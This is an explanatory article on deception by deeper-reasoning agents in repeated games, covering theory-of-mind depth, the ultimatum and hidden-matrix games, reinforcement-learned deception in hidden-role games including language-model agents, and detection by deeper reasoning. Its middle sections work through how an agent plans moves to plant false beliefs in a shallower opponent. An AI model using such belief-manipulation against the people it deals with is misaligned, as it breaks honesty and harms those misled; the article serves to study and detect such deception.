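# Detecting and deterring deception by a more sophisticated opponent of unknown type

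## Recursive reasoning about other players, and the two games used to study it

Deception by a more sophisticated opponent is a problem in game theory, artificial intelligence and cognitive science. It arises when two players meet repeatedly, each tries to work out what the other wants and will do next, and one reasons more deeply than the other. The deeper reasoner can predict what its partner will conclude from each move and choose moves that lead the partner to a wrong and harmful conclusion. The shallower reasoner does not know what type of opponent it faces, and may be unable to consider the correct type at all.

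Researchers study the problem with simulated agents, whose beliefs they can write down and check after every move. The relevant ability is theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others and using these to predict their actions. An agent can attribute a goal to someone ("she wants the window seat") or, with another level of nesting, a belief about the agent's own goal ("she thinks I want the window seat"). The number of levels an agent can represent is its depth of mentalising (DoM), which is numbered from −1 upwards.

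### Deception, lying and playing better

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Lying is making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Deception doesn't require a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. A true statement can also deceive, as when a traveller tells a suspicious acquaintance his real destination, expecting the acquaintance to assume the opposite. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive must cause a false belief to count as deception. The players in the two games described below cannot talk, so they can deceive only through their moves.

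The word "intentionally" is hard to apply when the deceiver is a program. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines it in terms of behaviour, saying that an agent intentionally causes the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. One agent then deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not itself believe the proposition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without intention, as a signal systematically producing false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. The choice between these definitions matters little for simulated planners, because their designers can inspect the calculation and see whether the agent picked a move for its effect on the other's beliefs.

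*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a deceptive policy. The policy must be worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other. For some stretch of the game, the victim must consider a wrong description of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one. This false belief must change what the victim does and leave the victim worse off. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim, so that the ploy stays hidden. The paper measures the victim's loss as regret, the gap between what the victim earns and what it would have earned if it had reasoned deeply enough to see through the ploy.

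Deception differs from merely playing better because the victim must hold a false belief and do worse because of it. A poker player who computes odds quickly will take money from a slower one, even if the slower one believes nothing false about the cards. A bluffer's profit comes from the other player's mistake about the cards and would disappear if someone corrected it. The victim cannot calculate its own regret, because that would require deeper recursive reasoning than it is capable of. Alon and colleagues instead use the reward it received minus the reward it expected, which it can observe. This is a rough substitute, since bad luck also produces a shortfall.

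These conditions work poorly when the victim's models leave out the deceiver altogether, because the true description then has probability zero and any wrong one is at least as probable, whatever the deceiver does. Alon and colleagues address this by applying the test separately to the features that the victim can represent, such as the deceiver's goals. They also use "deception" for the exploitation of a purely reactive opponent, which has no beliefs to falsify, though "manipulation" seems the better name. The requirement that the deceiver reason more deeply than the victim is narrower than ordinary usage, since people of equal cunning often deceive each other.

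### Unknown types

The economist John Harsanyi developed game theory's standard way of modeling players who lack information about each other. He defined a player's type as everything private that affects the player's decisions, and let the other players assign probabilities to the possible types. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) specify what the type of an artificial agent includes: its beliefs, the actions open to it, what it can observe and how reliably, its model of how actions change the world, its rewards, and how it weighs rewards over time. Alon and colleagues use the term "persona" for everything in the type except the beliefs. The persona stays fixed during a game while the beliefs change with every move, so predicting a player requires tracking both.

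Agents do this with Bayes' rule. An agent starts with a probability for each type, multiplies it by the probability that a player of that type would have made the observed move, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This raises the probability of types that were more likely to make the move. A type that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however well it explains the moves. If the opponent's type is not among those the agent considers, the agent will therefore tend to settle on whichever of them fits the moves best, and may become very confident in it.

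### Planning with beliefs about beliefs

The interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP) puts this updating inside an agent that plans ahead. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi built it by extending the POMDP, an older model in which a single agent cannot see the state of the world, holds probabilities over the possible states, and chooses actions for their expected long-run reward. In their running example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen for a growl, which gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure the prize is behind it, because at exactly 90% the expected value of opening is 9 − 10 = −1, the same as listening.

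The two-player version adds a second player who may also open doors, after which the tiger's position is random again. A plain POMDP agent can treat this player only as noise. It learns less from two growls on the left than it would if it were alone, because the tiger may have moved between them, and it never learns anything about the other player. An I-POMDP agent holds beliefs about both the tiger and the other player. It listens for the creak of the other player opening a door, estimates what that player has probably heard, and uses this estimate to predict what that player will do.

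Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly observe or alter another's beliefs or goals. An agent can therefore change another's mind only by changing what the other sees. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) call this indirect manipulation and distinguish it from tampering with the victim's learning rule. A deceiver in an I-POMDP can use only indirect manipulation.

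When both players see every move and the only uncertainty concerns the opponent, the belief update comes down to this:

$$b_t(\theta') \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} b_{t-1}(\theta)\; P(a_{\text{other}} \mid \theta)\; P(\theta' \mid \theta, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $b_{t-1}(\theta)$ is the probability that the agent gave to type $\theta$ before the round, and $P(a_{\text{other}} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that an opponent of that type would make the move it made. The last factor accounts for the opponent's own learning. An opponent of type $\theta$ becomes one of type $\theta'$ after seeing the agent's move, with the same persona but revised beliefs. If the opponent has no beliefs, this factor drops out, leaving ordinary Bayesian updating.

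The agent also needs a rule for turning beliefs into moves. For each action $a$ it works out $Q(a)$, the reward it expects from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. It then picks at random, favouring the better actions:

$$P(a) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is SoftMax choice, and $\tau$ is the temperature. As the temperature falls, play goes from nearly random to almost always choosing the best action. Alon and colleagues use a temperature of 0.1, at which an action worth 0.1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth 0.5 more is about 150 times as likely. Because some randomness always remains, an observer can attribute any unexpected move to chance.

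### The ladder of depth

A DoM(−1) agent, the lowest level, has no model of its opponent. It either reacts to what has just happened or ignores it. A DoM(0) agent assumes that its opponent is DoM(−1) and uses the opponent's moves to infer which DoM(−1) agent it is facing. A DoM(1) agent assumes that its opponent is DoM(0). It tracks the opponent's goals and what the opponent currently believes about it, and can foresee how each of its own moves will change that belief. A DoM(2) agent assumes that its opponent is DoM(1), so it is ready for moves meant to influence its beliefs.

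Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give an everyday example. A woman waves to a friend across the street and the friend does not wave back. The DoM(0) reading is that the friend did not see her. The DoM(1) reading is that the friend saw her and chose to ignore her. A still deeper reading is that the friend followed her to that street to upset her by pretending not to notice. In the story, the friend did not see her, so the shallowest reading is correct.

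Deeper nesting also requires much more computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if an agent considers M models at each level, solving a problem nested l levels deep means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level and three levels, that is about a thousand. With unlimited nesting, an agent can in general only approach the exact solution.

The ladder as described follows a strict rule: a DoM(k) agent takes its opponent to be exactly DoM(k−1). Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, propose a looser one, in which a player expects a mixture of everyone below. They count steps of thinking from 0, and their step-0 player, who chooses at random, corresponds to DoM(−1). They assume that the number of steps in the population follows a Poisson distribution. A k-step player knows the relative shares of all the shallower players and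 supposes that nobody else exists:

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad h < k$$

where $f(h)$ is the true share of h-step players and $g_k(h)$ the share that the k-step player believes in. An average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many experimental games, which puts the typical person between DoM(0) and DoM(1). At that average, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more. A two-step player rescales the bottom two shares and expects 40% random players and 60% one-step players.

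The difference shows up in a game where everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Random players average 50, so one-step players say about 33. A two-step player on the strict rule expects everyone else to say 33, so it says 22. On the looser rule it expects an average of 40 and says 27. Real groups average between 20 and 35, which does little to settle which rule is right, and Camerer and colleagues grant that the strict rule fits the data about as well as theirs. They object that it has strange consequences. The more steps a player reasons through, the less accurate its beliefs about the population become, and in a game about entering a market, the predictions flip back and forth depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

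Under either rule, a player cannot model an equal or a superior, because modeling a mind that contains the player's own full model would lead to self-reference. With the shares above, a two-step player gives no weight to the 44% of people who reason at least two steps. The rules differ in which lower levels a player can model. A strict DoM(2) agent cannot model an opponent that merely reacts, and will interpret its moves as strategic. In the paranoia study's simulations, Alon and colleagues relax this slightly by keeping a random player among the DoM(2) agent's models. They leave the full set of lower levels to future work.

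### The iterated ultimatum game

The ℵ-IPOMDP experiments use the ultimatum game, in which both players gain from agreement, and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This difference affects how players can defend themselves, because refusing to cooperate can hurt an opponent in the ultimatum game but has no equivalent in the zero-sum game.

A sender and a receiver play the ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, the sender gets an endowment of 1 and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts an offer of *a*, it gets *a* and the sender keeps 1 − *a*. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round.

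The simplest senders are DoM(−1). A random sender makes each of the eleven offers with equal probability and ignores the response. A threshold sender wants to keep a minimum share, either 0.1 or 0.5, and values an accepted offer a at 1 − a minus that threshold. It keeps a range of offers to consider, in which an accepted offer becomes the new ceiling and a refused offer becomes the new floor. It chooses within the range by SoftMax and considers only the current round, so it starts with low offers and raises them when the receiver refuses. Once refusals have pushed it to its limit, it stops conceding and makes the offer that gives it zero utility.

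The DoM(0) receiver knows that these three types exist but not which one it faces. In the paranoia study, it starts by giving them equal probability. If the sender's temperature is 0.1 and its opening offers range from 0.1 upwards, a threshold sender opens with 0.1 about 63% of the time and with 0.5 about 1% of the time, while a random sender makes each of these offers 9% of the time. The receiver's probability for "random" therefore falls from 33% to 7% after an opening offer of 0.1 and rises to 80% after one of 0.5. The receiver cannot tell the two threshold types apart from the opening offer, because subtracting a constant from every payoff leaves the SoftMax probabilities unchanged. Their behaviour differs only later, when one of them reaches its limit.

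The receiver's best policy depends on which type of sender it faces. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept every offer, which yields 0.5 a round on average. A threshold sender raises its next offer when refused, so the receiver does better by turning down low offers early on. A DoM(1) sender can simulate this reasoning and therefore has a reason to look random. It also has a threshold, either 0.1 or 0.5, and plans over all the remaining rounds.

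### The hidden-matrix game

The zero-sum game is adapted from one that the game theorist Shmuel Zamir analysed in 1992. One player chooses a row, Top or Bottom, and the other chooses a column, Left, Middle or Right. The payoffs come from one of two matrices, whose entries show how much the row player wins and the column player loses.

| G₁ | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
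| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |

| G₂ | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

One of two payoff matrices, G₁ or G₂, is chosen at random with equal probability before play begins and used for all 12 rounds. The column player is never told which. The row player is told with probability one half, and the column player doesn't know whether it was. In each round, both players move simultaneously and then see each other's move. They learn their winnings only at the end, so the column player can infer the matrix only from the row player's moves.

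If both players knew the matrix, the column player would choose Middle in G₁ and Left in G₂, and neither player would win anything. A column player who chooses Left in G₁ or Middle in G₂ loses 4 a round. The column player can hedge by choosing Right, which averages zero against a row player whose choices don't depend on the matrix but loses 2 every round to one who plays Top in G₁ and Bottom in G₂. An informed row player therefore has an advantage, but loses it by using it openly, because its moves reveal the matrix.

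Alon and colleagues simulate row players at DoM(−1) and DoM(1), and column players at DoM(0) and DoM(2). The informed DoM(−1) row player assumes that each column is equally likely. In G₁ it therefore values Top at (4 + 0 + 2)/3 = 2 and Bottom at 2/3, and at a temperature of 0.1 it almost always plays Top. In G₂ the values are reversed and it plays Bottom. A row player that reasoned the same way without knowing the matrix would be indifferent between the rows. Suppose a DoM(0) column player starts with a probability of one half on "uninformed" and one quarter on each informed type. After seeing Top three times in a row, it assigns 80% to a row player that knows the matrix is G₁ and 20% to an uninformed one, and it chooses Middle. This inference is sound if the row player is DoM(−1), but a DoM(1) row player can predict every step of it and open with the misleading row.

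## How a deeper reasoner deceives a shallower one

A DoM(0) player follows fixed rules to update its beliefs from its opponent's moves and to choose its own moves from those beliefs. An opponent that knows the rules can work out in advance how its moves will affect the player's beliefs and actions. In the two games described above, both players know the starting probabilities and see every move, so the deceiver can calculate these effects exactly, including the victim's belief after any history.

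A DoM(1) player does this whenever it plans. For each possible move, it calculates how the victim would revise its beliefs, how the victim would then play, and what it could earn against that play in the remaining rounds. It favours the move with the highest total. Twelve rounds of the ultimatum game, with eleven possible offers and two possible answers in each, allow about 10¹⁶ histories, so Alon and colleagues' DoM(1) agents sample possible futures instead of checking them all.

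The calculation favors moves that give the partner true information if both players want the same thing, but a false belief may be worth more if their interests conflict. It contains no separate aim of deceiving. Alon and colleagues mention an earlier buying-and-selling task in which a buyer shows interest in an item it doesn't want, so that the watching seller will charge less for the one it does want. A deceiver with a model of its victim can use such tricks from the first move. Without a model, it could find them by trial and error, but it would need many rounds against a victim that neither adapts nor gets irritated.

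*AVCORP* (2026), a study of deception among language-model agents in the hidden-role game Avalon, likewise describes a deceiver as someone who models the target's beliefs and reasons one level above the target.

### What a move earns now and later

Alon and colleagues split the effect of a move on the deceiver's reward into an immediate part and a delayed part. The immediate part is what the move earns in the current round, given how the victim is likely to play. The delayed part arises because the victim sees the move and plays differently afterwards. For a small change in the deceiver's current policy $\pi_t$, the effect that runs through the victim's beliefs is

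$$\frac{\partial V_{t+1}}{\partial \pi_t} \;=\; \frac{\partial V_{t+1}}{\partial \pi^{v}_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi^{v}_{t+1}}{\partial b^{v}_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial b^{v}_{t+1}}{\partial \pi_t}$$

where $V_{t+1}$ is what the deceiver expects to earn from the next round onwards, and $b^{v}_{t+1}$ and $\pi^{v}_{t+1}$ are the victim's beliefs and policy in that round. Read from right to left, the factors measure how far the deceiver's play shifts the victim's beliefs, how far those beliefs change the victim's play, and how much the changed play is worth to the deceiver.

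If any factor is zero, the deceiver gains nothing by manipulating beliefs. This happens, for example, when the victim is already certain whom it faces or would play the same way against every type. In the last round there is no future play to influence, so only the immediate part remains.

A deceptive opening often sacrifices immediate reward but makes up the loss later. Alon and colleagues compare it to a gambit, a sacrifice in chess made for a later advantage. In the ultimatum game, the deceiver can benefit in the same round, because the receiver sees the offer before answering and may act on the false belief right away.

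Apart from the deceiver's greater depth, the conditions for a deceptive policy can all be written as inequalities that a simulation can check:

$$V^{\text{deceptive}} \ge V^{\text{other}}, \qquad P_v(\theta_{\text{false}} \mid h_t) \ge P_v(\theta_{\text{true}} \mid h_t), \qquad r^v_t - E[r^v_t] < 0$$

Here $V$ is the value of a policy to the deceiver, $P_v(\theta \mid h_t)$ is the probability the victim assigns to type $\theta$ after the history $h_t$, and $r^v_t$ is the victim's reward. If the victim reasons more deeply, the deceiver can also mislead it about what the deceiver believes. For example, the deceiver might persuade the victim that it is a friend and that it considers the victim a friend too.

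### Posing as a random sender

A DoM(0) receiver in the ultimatum game accepts any offer from a sender it believes is random, so a DoM(1) sender benefits from appearing random. To do so, it must open with an offer that a threshold sender would hardly ever make.

Here is one such update as an illustration, using the settings from the paranoia study by Alon and colleagues. The SoftMax temperature is 0.01, offers start at 0, and the receiver gives each of the three sender types a probability of one third. A threshold sender almost always opens with 0. It opens with 0.1 with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, while a random sender does so with a probability of 1/11, or 0.091. After an opening offer of 0.1, the receiver's belief is

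$$P(\text{random} \mid 0.1) = \frac{0.091}{0.091 + 0.00005 + 0.00005} \approx 0.999$$

An opening offer of 0 would have left the probability of "random" at about 4%. Giving up a tenth of one endowment has persuaded the receiver that resistance is useless. In the simulations, DoM(1) senders opened with offers between 0.1 and 0.4, then repeatedly made the lowest offer the receiver would accept.

A run of identical low offers doesn't give the sender away. Alon and colleagues explain that this is because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence, so twelve offers of 0.1 are as probable as twelve mixed ones. This explanation is incomplete because the belief also depends on how likely the offers are under the other types, and at a temperature of 0.01 they are very unlikely. A threshold sender whose offer of 0.1 has just succeeded would drop to 0, so each repetition of 0.1 is further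 evidence for "random".

A deceiver posing as a random sender has to offer more when simple senders are less predictable. At the temperature of 0.1 that Alon and colleagues use in the 2026 paper, an opening offer of 0.1 looks like it came from a threshold sender. With equal starting probabilities, the deceiver has to open with at least 0.4 to make "random" more likely than not. Low offers afterwards make "random" less likely again. If the receiver accepts an opening offer of 0.5, it gives "random" a probability of 80%, but a second offer of 0.1 should lower this to about 36%. The deceiver could bring the probability back up by raising an offer that the receiver has just accepted, which a threshold sender never does. These calculations don't fully explain the result that Alon and colleagues report, in which the sender opened high and then cut its offers sharply, but the receiver still favoured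 "random" in all twelve rounds.

With much more noise, beliefs are of little use to either player. Alon and colleagues also ran the game at a temperature of 1.0, where a threshold sender opens with 0 about 14% of the time and with 0.1 about 13%, so the receiver learns very little from a single offer. The receiver still mistook the DoM(1) sender for a random one, but with less confidence.

In the 2026 simulations, Alon and colleagues found that a sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. If the receiver expects the even split that a random sender gives on average, the first sender would keep about 0.70 of each endowment and the second about 0.85. The second sender probably gains more because it places no value on an accepted offer of 0.5, so it has more reason to cut its offers.

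The receiver earned less than it expected but didn't change its behaviour, because it updates its beliefs only on the offers. To notice the shortfall, it would need a separate test of whether any type fits at all, which a later section describes.

Two features of the receiver limit what the sender can take. One is the lowest offer the receiver will accept. Some receivers in the paranoia study wanted more than 0.35, so a sender had to give them 0.4 however thoroughly it had misled them. The other is the list of types the receiver considers. A receiver whose list left out random senders could not mistake anyone for one, but it would misread senders who really are random. Removing that type also might not end the deception because, as Alon and colleagues point out, the deceiver only needs some type that the victim treats more favourably than the deceiver's true type.

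### Opening with the misleading row

In the hidden-matrix game, a deceiver misleads its victim about the payoffs as well as about itself. Suppose the matrix is G₁ and the row player knows it. The column player starts, as before, with a probability of one half on "uninformed" and one quarter on each informed type. It expects to lose 2 on average with Left or Middle and 1 with Right, so it opens with Right. Against Right, the row player wins 2 with Top, the row that an informed DoM(−1) player would choose, and loses 2 with Bottom. Playing Bottom to mislead the column player therefore leaves the row player 4 worse off in the first round.

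Bottom is the row that an informed DoM(−1) player would choose in G₂. After seeing Bottom once, the column player assigns a 50% probability to the row player knowing that the matrix is G₂ and 50% to it being uninformed, so Left and Right look equally good. After a second Bottom, the probability of an informed G₂ player rises to 67% and Left looks best. Left would be safe in G₂, but the matrix is G₁, where Left is the worst column and the column player loses 4 a round by choosing it. As long as the column player keeps choosing Left, the row player wins 4 with either row, so it can keep playing Bottom without losing anything.

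Leaving out the small amount of SoftMax noise, the row player's winnings in this illustration are:

| | Always Top (honest) | Always Bottom (misleading) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Round 2, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Each of rounds 3 to 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 39 |

The column player loses whatever the row player wins, so the misleading policy produces a gap of 78 points between them, or 6.5 per round. Alon and colleagues report an average gap of 7 points, which is close if their figure is also per round (the maximum per-round gap is 8). Their simulated row player starts with the misleading row and changes its policy afterwards, but for simplicity the row player in the illustration always plays Bottom.

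The players learn their winnings only at the end, which helps the deceiver. A column player that saw itself lose 4 in the third round would know at once that the matrix was G₁. The policy is still risky, because the deceiver loses 2 in G₁ if it plays Bottom and the column player chooses Right. A deceived DoM(0) column player won't choose Right, but a DoM(2) player will, because it expects the deception.

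### Learning to deceive in hidden-role games

The deceivers described so far start with a correct model of their victim. Agents can also learn to mislead others by reinforcement, repeating actions that earned rewards. Researchers have studied this in games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, in which players have secret roles. Unlike the DoM(0) player, who cannot represent the deceiver at all, everyone in these games knows that the group may contain an enemy and has to work out who it is.

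*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game called Rescue the General. In its main scenario, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green lumberjack harvests trees. The blue players cannot see which team anyone else is on, and nobody can talk, so they have to judge the other players by how they move and shoot.

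The researchers gave some red players a bonus for misleading others about their role. For each action $a$ and each observer, the agent estimates

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{true}}(a)}{\sum_{z} P(z)\,\pi_z(a)}$$

Here $\pi_z(a)$ is the probability that a player in role $z$ would take action $a$ in what the observer believes to be the agent's situation, $\pi_{\text{true}}(a)$ is that probability for the agent's actual role, and $P(z)$ is the probability the observer gives to role $z$. ρ is the factor by which a Bayesian observer would multiply its belief in the agent's true role. The bonus is −log ρ, so it is about −0.69 for an action that doubles this belief and about +0.69 for one that halves it. The estimate depends on what the observer knows, so red can shoot at the general in front of a blue player without a penalty if that player doesn't realise the general is there.

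Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus, which made up roughly a quarter of red's reward, and four without it. By the end of training, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.707 to other players' true roles when red had no bonus, and 0.617 when it did. A blue player that ignored its observations and used only the number of players on each team would score 0.659, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95% ranges (0.707 ± 0.07 and 0.617 ± 0.08) overlap and both include 0.659.

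Red also gained little from blue's false beliefs because they did not change blue's play enough. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale where −10 means that blue always completes the rescue. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against the deceptive players but eventually learned one.

Red players without the bonus didn't learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be less useful to red than they had expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy is hard to discover. To their surprise, the green player became deceptive without a bonus. They suspect that red had learned to pose as green, which made blue hostile to green players and gave green a reason to hide what it was.

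*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that the method works only in settings with discrete actions that others can observe, a stable group of players with identifiable roles, and opponents that reason about the probabilities of those roles.

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) showed that agents can learn to hide their role without a specific reward for doing so. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while an impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. If another crewmate sees this, the group immediately votes on whom to jail. The impostor earned rewards for freezing crewmates and for winning, but none for misleading anyone. In some runs, it learned to freeze only crewmates who were alone.

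This is closer to concealment than to deception as defined earlier, since it keeps the others ignorant and need not make them believe anything false. It also often wasn't enough to win. When Kopparapu and colleagues gave the agents extra training in identifying roles, the impostor came to dominate in five of ten runs, compared with all ten without that training. The crewmates came to dominate in the other five, three times mainly by voting the impostor out and twice mainly by finishing their task.

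Later experiments use language models, which can mislead each other in conversation. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), crewmates and impostors trained against each other over several rounds, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The paper suggests that impostors can blend in by copying how earlier speakers talked.

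Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had much the same difficulty as Aitchison and colleagues did with red. They rewarded models only for winning, in six games and in both honest and deceptive roles, and the models didn't reliably improve. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. A win or a loss gives a model little information about which of its many statements and votes helped. The models did learn to steer other players' votes when the reward measured that effect directly. The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may need less help.

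## Spotting deception by reasoning one level deeper

Deceivers succeed in the ultimatum and hidden-matrix games because their victims have no model of an opponent who plans around the victims' beliefs. A DoM(2) player has a deeper model, in which it expects a DoM(1) opponent, and it detects the deception. However, it misjudges some simple opponents that a DoM(0) player judges correctly, and a DoM(3) opponent can deceive it.

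### What a player cannot model

*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) introduces step-by-step reasoning with the story of Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty. Holmes takes the train towards Dover, correctly expects Moriarty to overtake him on a faster one, and gets off at an earlier stop. But a Moriarty who had foreseen this would have got off early too, and a Holmes who had foreseen that would have stayed on the train. Thinking further helps Holmes only if he knows how far Moriarty has thought. In the paper's model, players can learn about each other's level of reasoning as they play, but they can only learn levels below their own.

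This limit arises because a DoM(k) player predicts its opponent by simulating the opponent's reasoning. If the opponent were also DoM(k), or deeper, the simulation would have to include the player's own unfinished calculation, so the player would need the result of that calculation in order to carry it out.

A designer might add the deceiver's moves to the DoM(0) receiver's list as one more fixed pattern, such as a sender who opens with 0.1 and keeps repeating it, so that the receiver can recognise that sender. But the sender chose those moves to fool a receiver with the old list. A sender that knows the new list has a reason to choose different moves, which may not be on it. This cycle ends only if the list contains the deceiver's best plan against a receiver with that same list, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium. Alon and colleagues object that an equilibrium requires common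 knowledge, meaning that each player knows what the other knows, and so on without end.

Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, state the limit formally. They define order by the number of times a person switches perspective, so "Amy knows that Ben knows that Amy knows" is second-order. Someone reasoning at order *m* can attribute only orders below *m* to other people, and no order above *m* to herself. Without the second restriction, a person at order 0 could imagine being at order 2 and from there attribute order 1 to somebody else. In an earlier logic by the same researchers, people always attributed exactly one order less than their own. They now think this may be unrealistic, since an adult capable of second-order reasoning may still attribute order 0 to an animal or a small child.

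The self-reference limit allows a player to model opponents at every level below its own. A separate, stricter assumption restricts a DoM(2) player to modelling DoM(1) opponents, and this assumption causes most of the errors described later in this section.

The limit also doesn't stop a player from knowing that deeper opponents exist. A beginner at chess can be sure that a grandmaster has a plan without being able to work out what it is or predict the next move. Alon and colleagues make a similar point about people who sense a plot they cannot fully conceive. A player can also learn by trial and error what works against a deeper opponent, as agents built by Yu and colleagues (2021) do. According to Alon and colleagues, those agents cannot detect that an opponent has outgrown their model, so they don't know when to start learning again.

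### Buyers who hide what they want

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, followed deception and the response to it up four steps of the ladder. A buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at one end and an orange at the other, walks to one of them and eats it. A seller watches and then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's total reward is

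$$U = r(i_1) - d(i_1) + r(i_3) - m(i_3)$$

where $i_1$ is the fruit it eats in the maze, $i_3$ is the fruit it buys, $r$ is how much it values a fruit, $d$ is the distance it walks and $m$ is the price. The seller earns $m(i_3)$. It knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes, and it starts out considering every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. The values of the two fruits always add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

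A DoM(−1) buyer makes each choice separately. Because of the fixed sums, it heads for the apple whenever it values the apple at more than its distance. If the buyer chose an apple 8 steps away, a DoM(0) seller can therefore infer that the apple must be worth at least 8 to the buyer, so the seller charges just under 8.

A DoM(1) buyer knows that the seller will reason this way. Suppose the buyer's choices involve no randomness, the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If it fetches the orange, it gains 0.5. The seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 and charges about 9, so the buyer gains another 0.5 in the shop and ends with 1. If it eats the apple instead, it loses 0.5 in the maze. The seller then thinks the apple could be worth anything from 1 to 10, and its best price is about 5 for each fruit. The buyer gains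 4.5 by buying the orange for 5 and ends with 4.

In the simulations, the DoM(1) buyer took the apple regardless of its tastes when the apple was no more than about 2 steps away. It distorted its choices less when it had to give up more to do so. With the apple 7 steps away, an honest buyer is equally likely to choose either fruit if it values the apple at 7, but the DoM(1) buyer had to value it at about 7.5. By passing up an apple it preferred, the DoM(1) buyer led the seller to overestimate its taste for oranges and got the apple at a discount.

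Alon and colleagues measured how much the buyer gave away by the mutual information between its tastes and its choice in the maze:

$$I(r; a_1) = H(a_1) - H(a_1 \mid r)$$

$H(a_1)$ is the uncertainty about the choice when the buyer's tastes are unknown, and $H(a_1 \mid r)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. If an honest buyer chooses without randomness, the choice reveals one bit when the fruits are equally far away, but only about 0.47 bits when the apple is 1 step away, because the honest buyer then takes the apple nine times out of ten. The DoM(1) buyer always takes the apple at that distance, so its choice reveals nothing.

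A DoM(2) seller models this buyer and stops treating a nearby choice as evidence. To measure this scepticism, Alon and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the seller's beliefs stay the same and grows as they change:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_r p(r \mid a_1)\,\log_2 \frac{p(r \mid a_1)}{p(r)}$$

In the example, the DoM(0) seller rules out apple values below 1, which changes its beliefs by about 0.15 bits, while the DoM(2) seller's beliefs stay the same. But if the buyer walks past a nearby orange to a distant apple, the DoM(2) seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, since a buyer trying to mislead the seller would have taken the orange.

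Scepticism keeps the seller from forming a false belief, but it can't recover information the buyer has withheld. A seller that learns nothing about the buyer's tastes also does best by charging about 5 for each fruit, so the buyer in the example still gets its orange for about 5.

A DoM(3) buyer can deceive the DoM(2) seller slightly when the fruits are about equally far away, but otherwise behaves much like the DoM(1) buyer. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in settings like this one. Their setting leaves little room for more elaborate schemes, because the players meet only once and the seller can't raise one price without lowering the other.

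### What DoM(2) gains in the repeated games

The two repeated games give a deeper player more to gain. In the hidden-matrix game, a DoM(1) row player who knows that the matrix is G₁ opens with Bottom, and a DoM(0) column player takes this as evidence for G₂. A DoM(2) column player works out which matrix would lead a DoM(1) player to choose Bottom, concludes that it is G₁ and chooses Right. The row player then loses 2 each time it plays Bottom. In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, the DoM(2) player earned 2 a round, which would come to 24 over a full game, whereas the DoM(0) player in the previous section's illustration lost 39.

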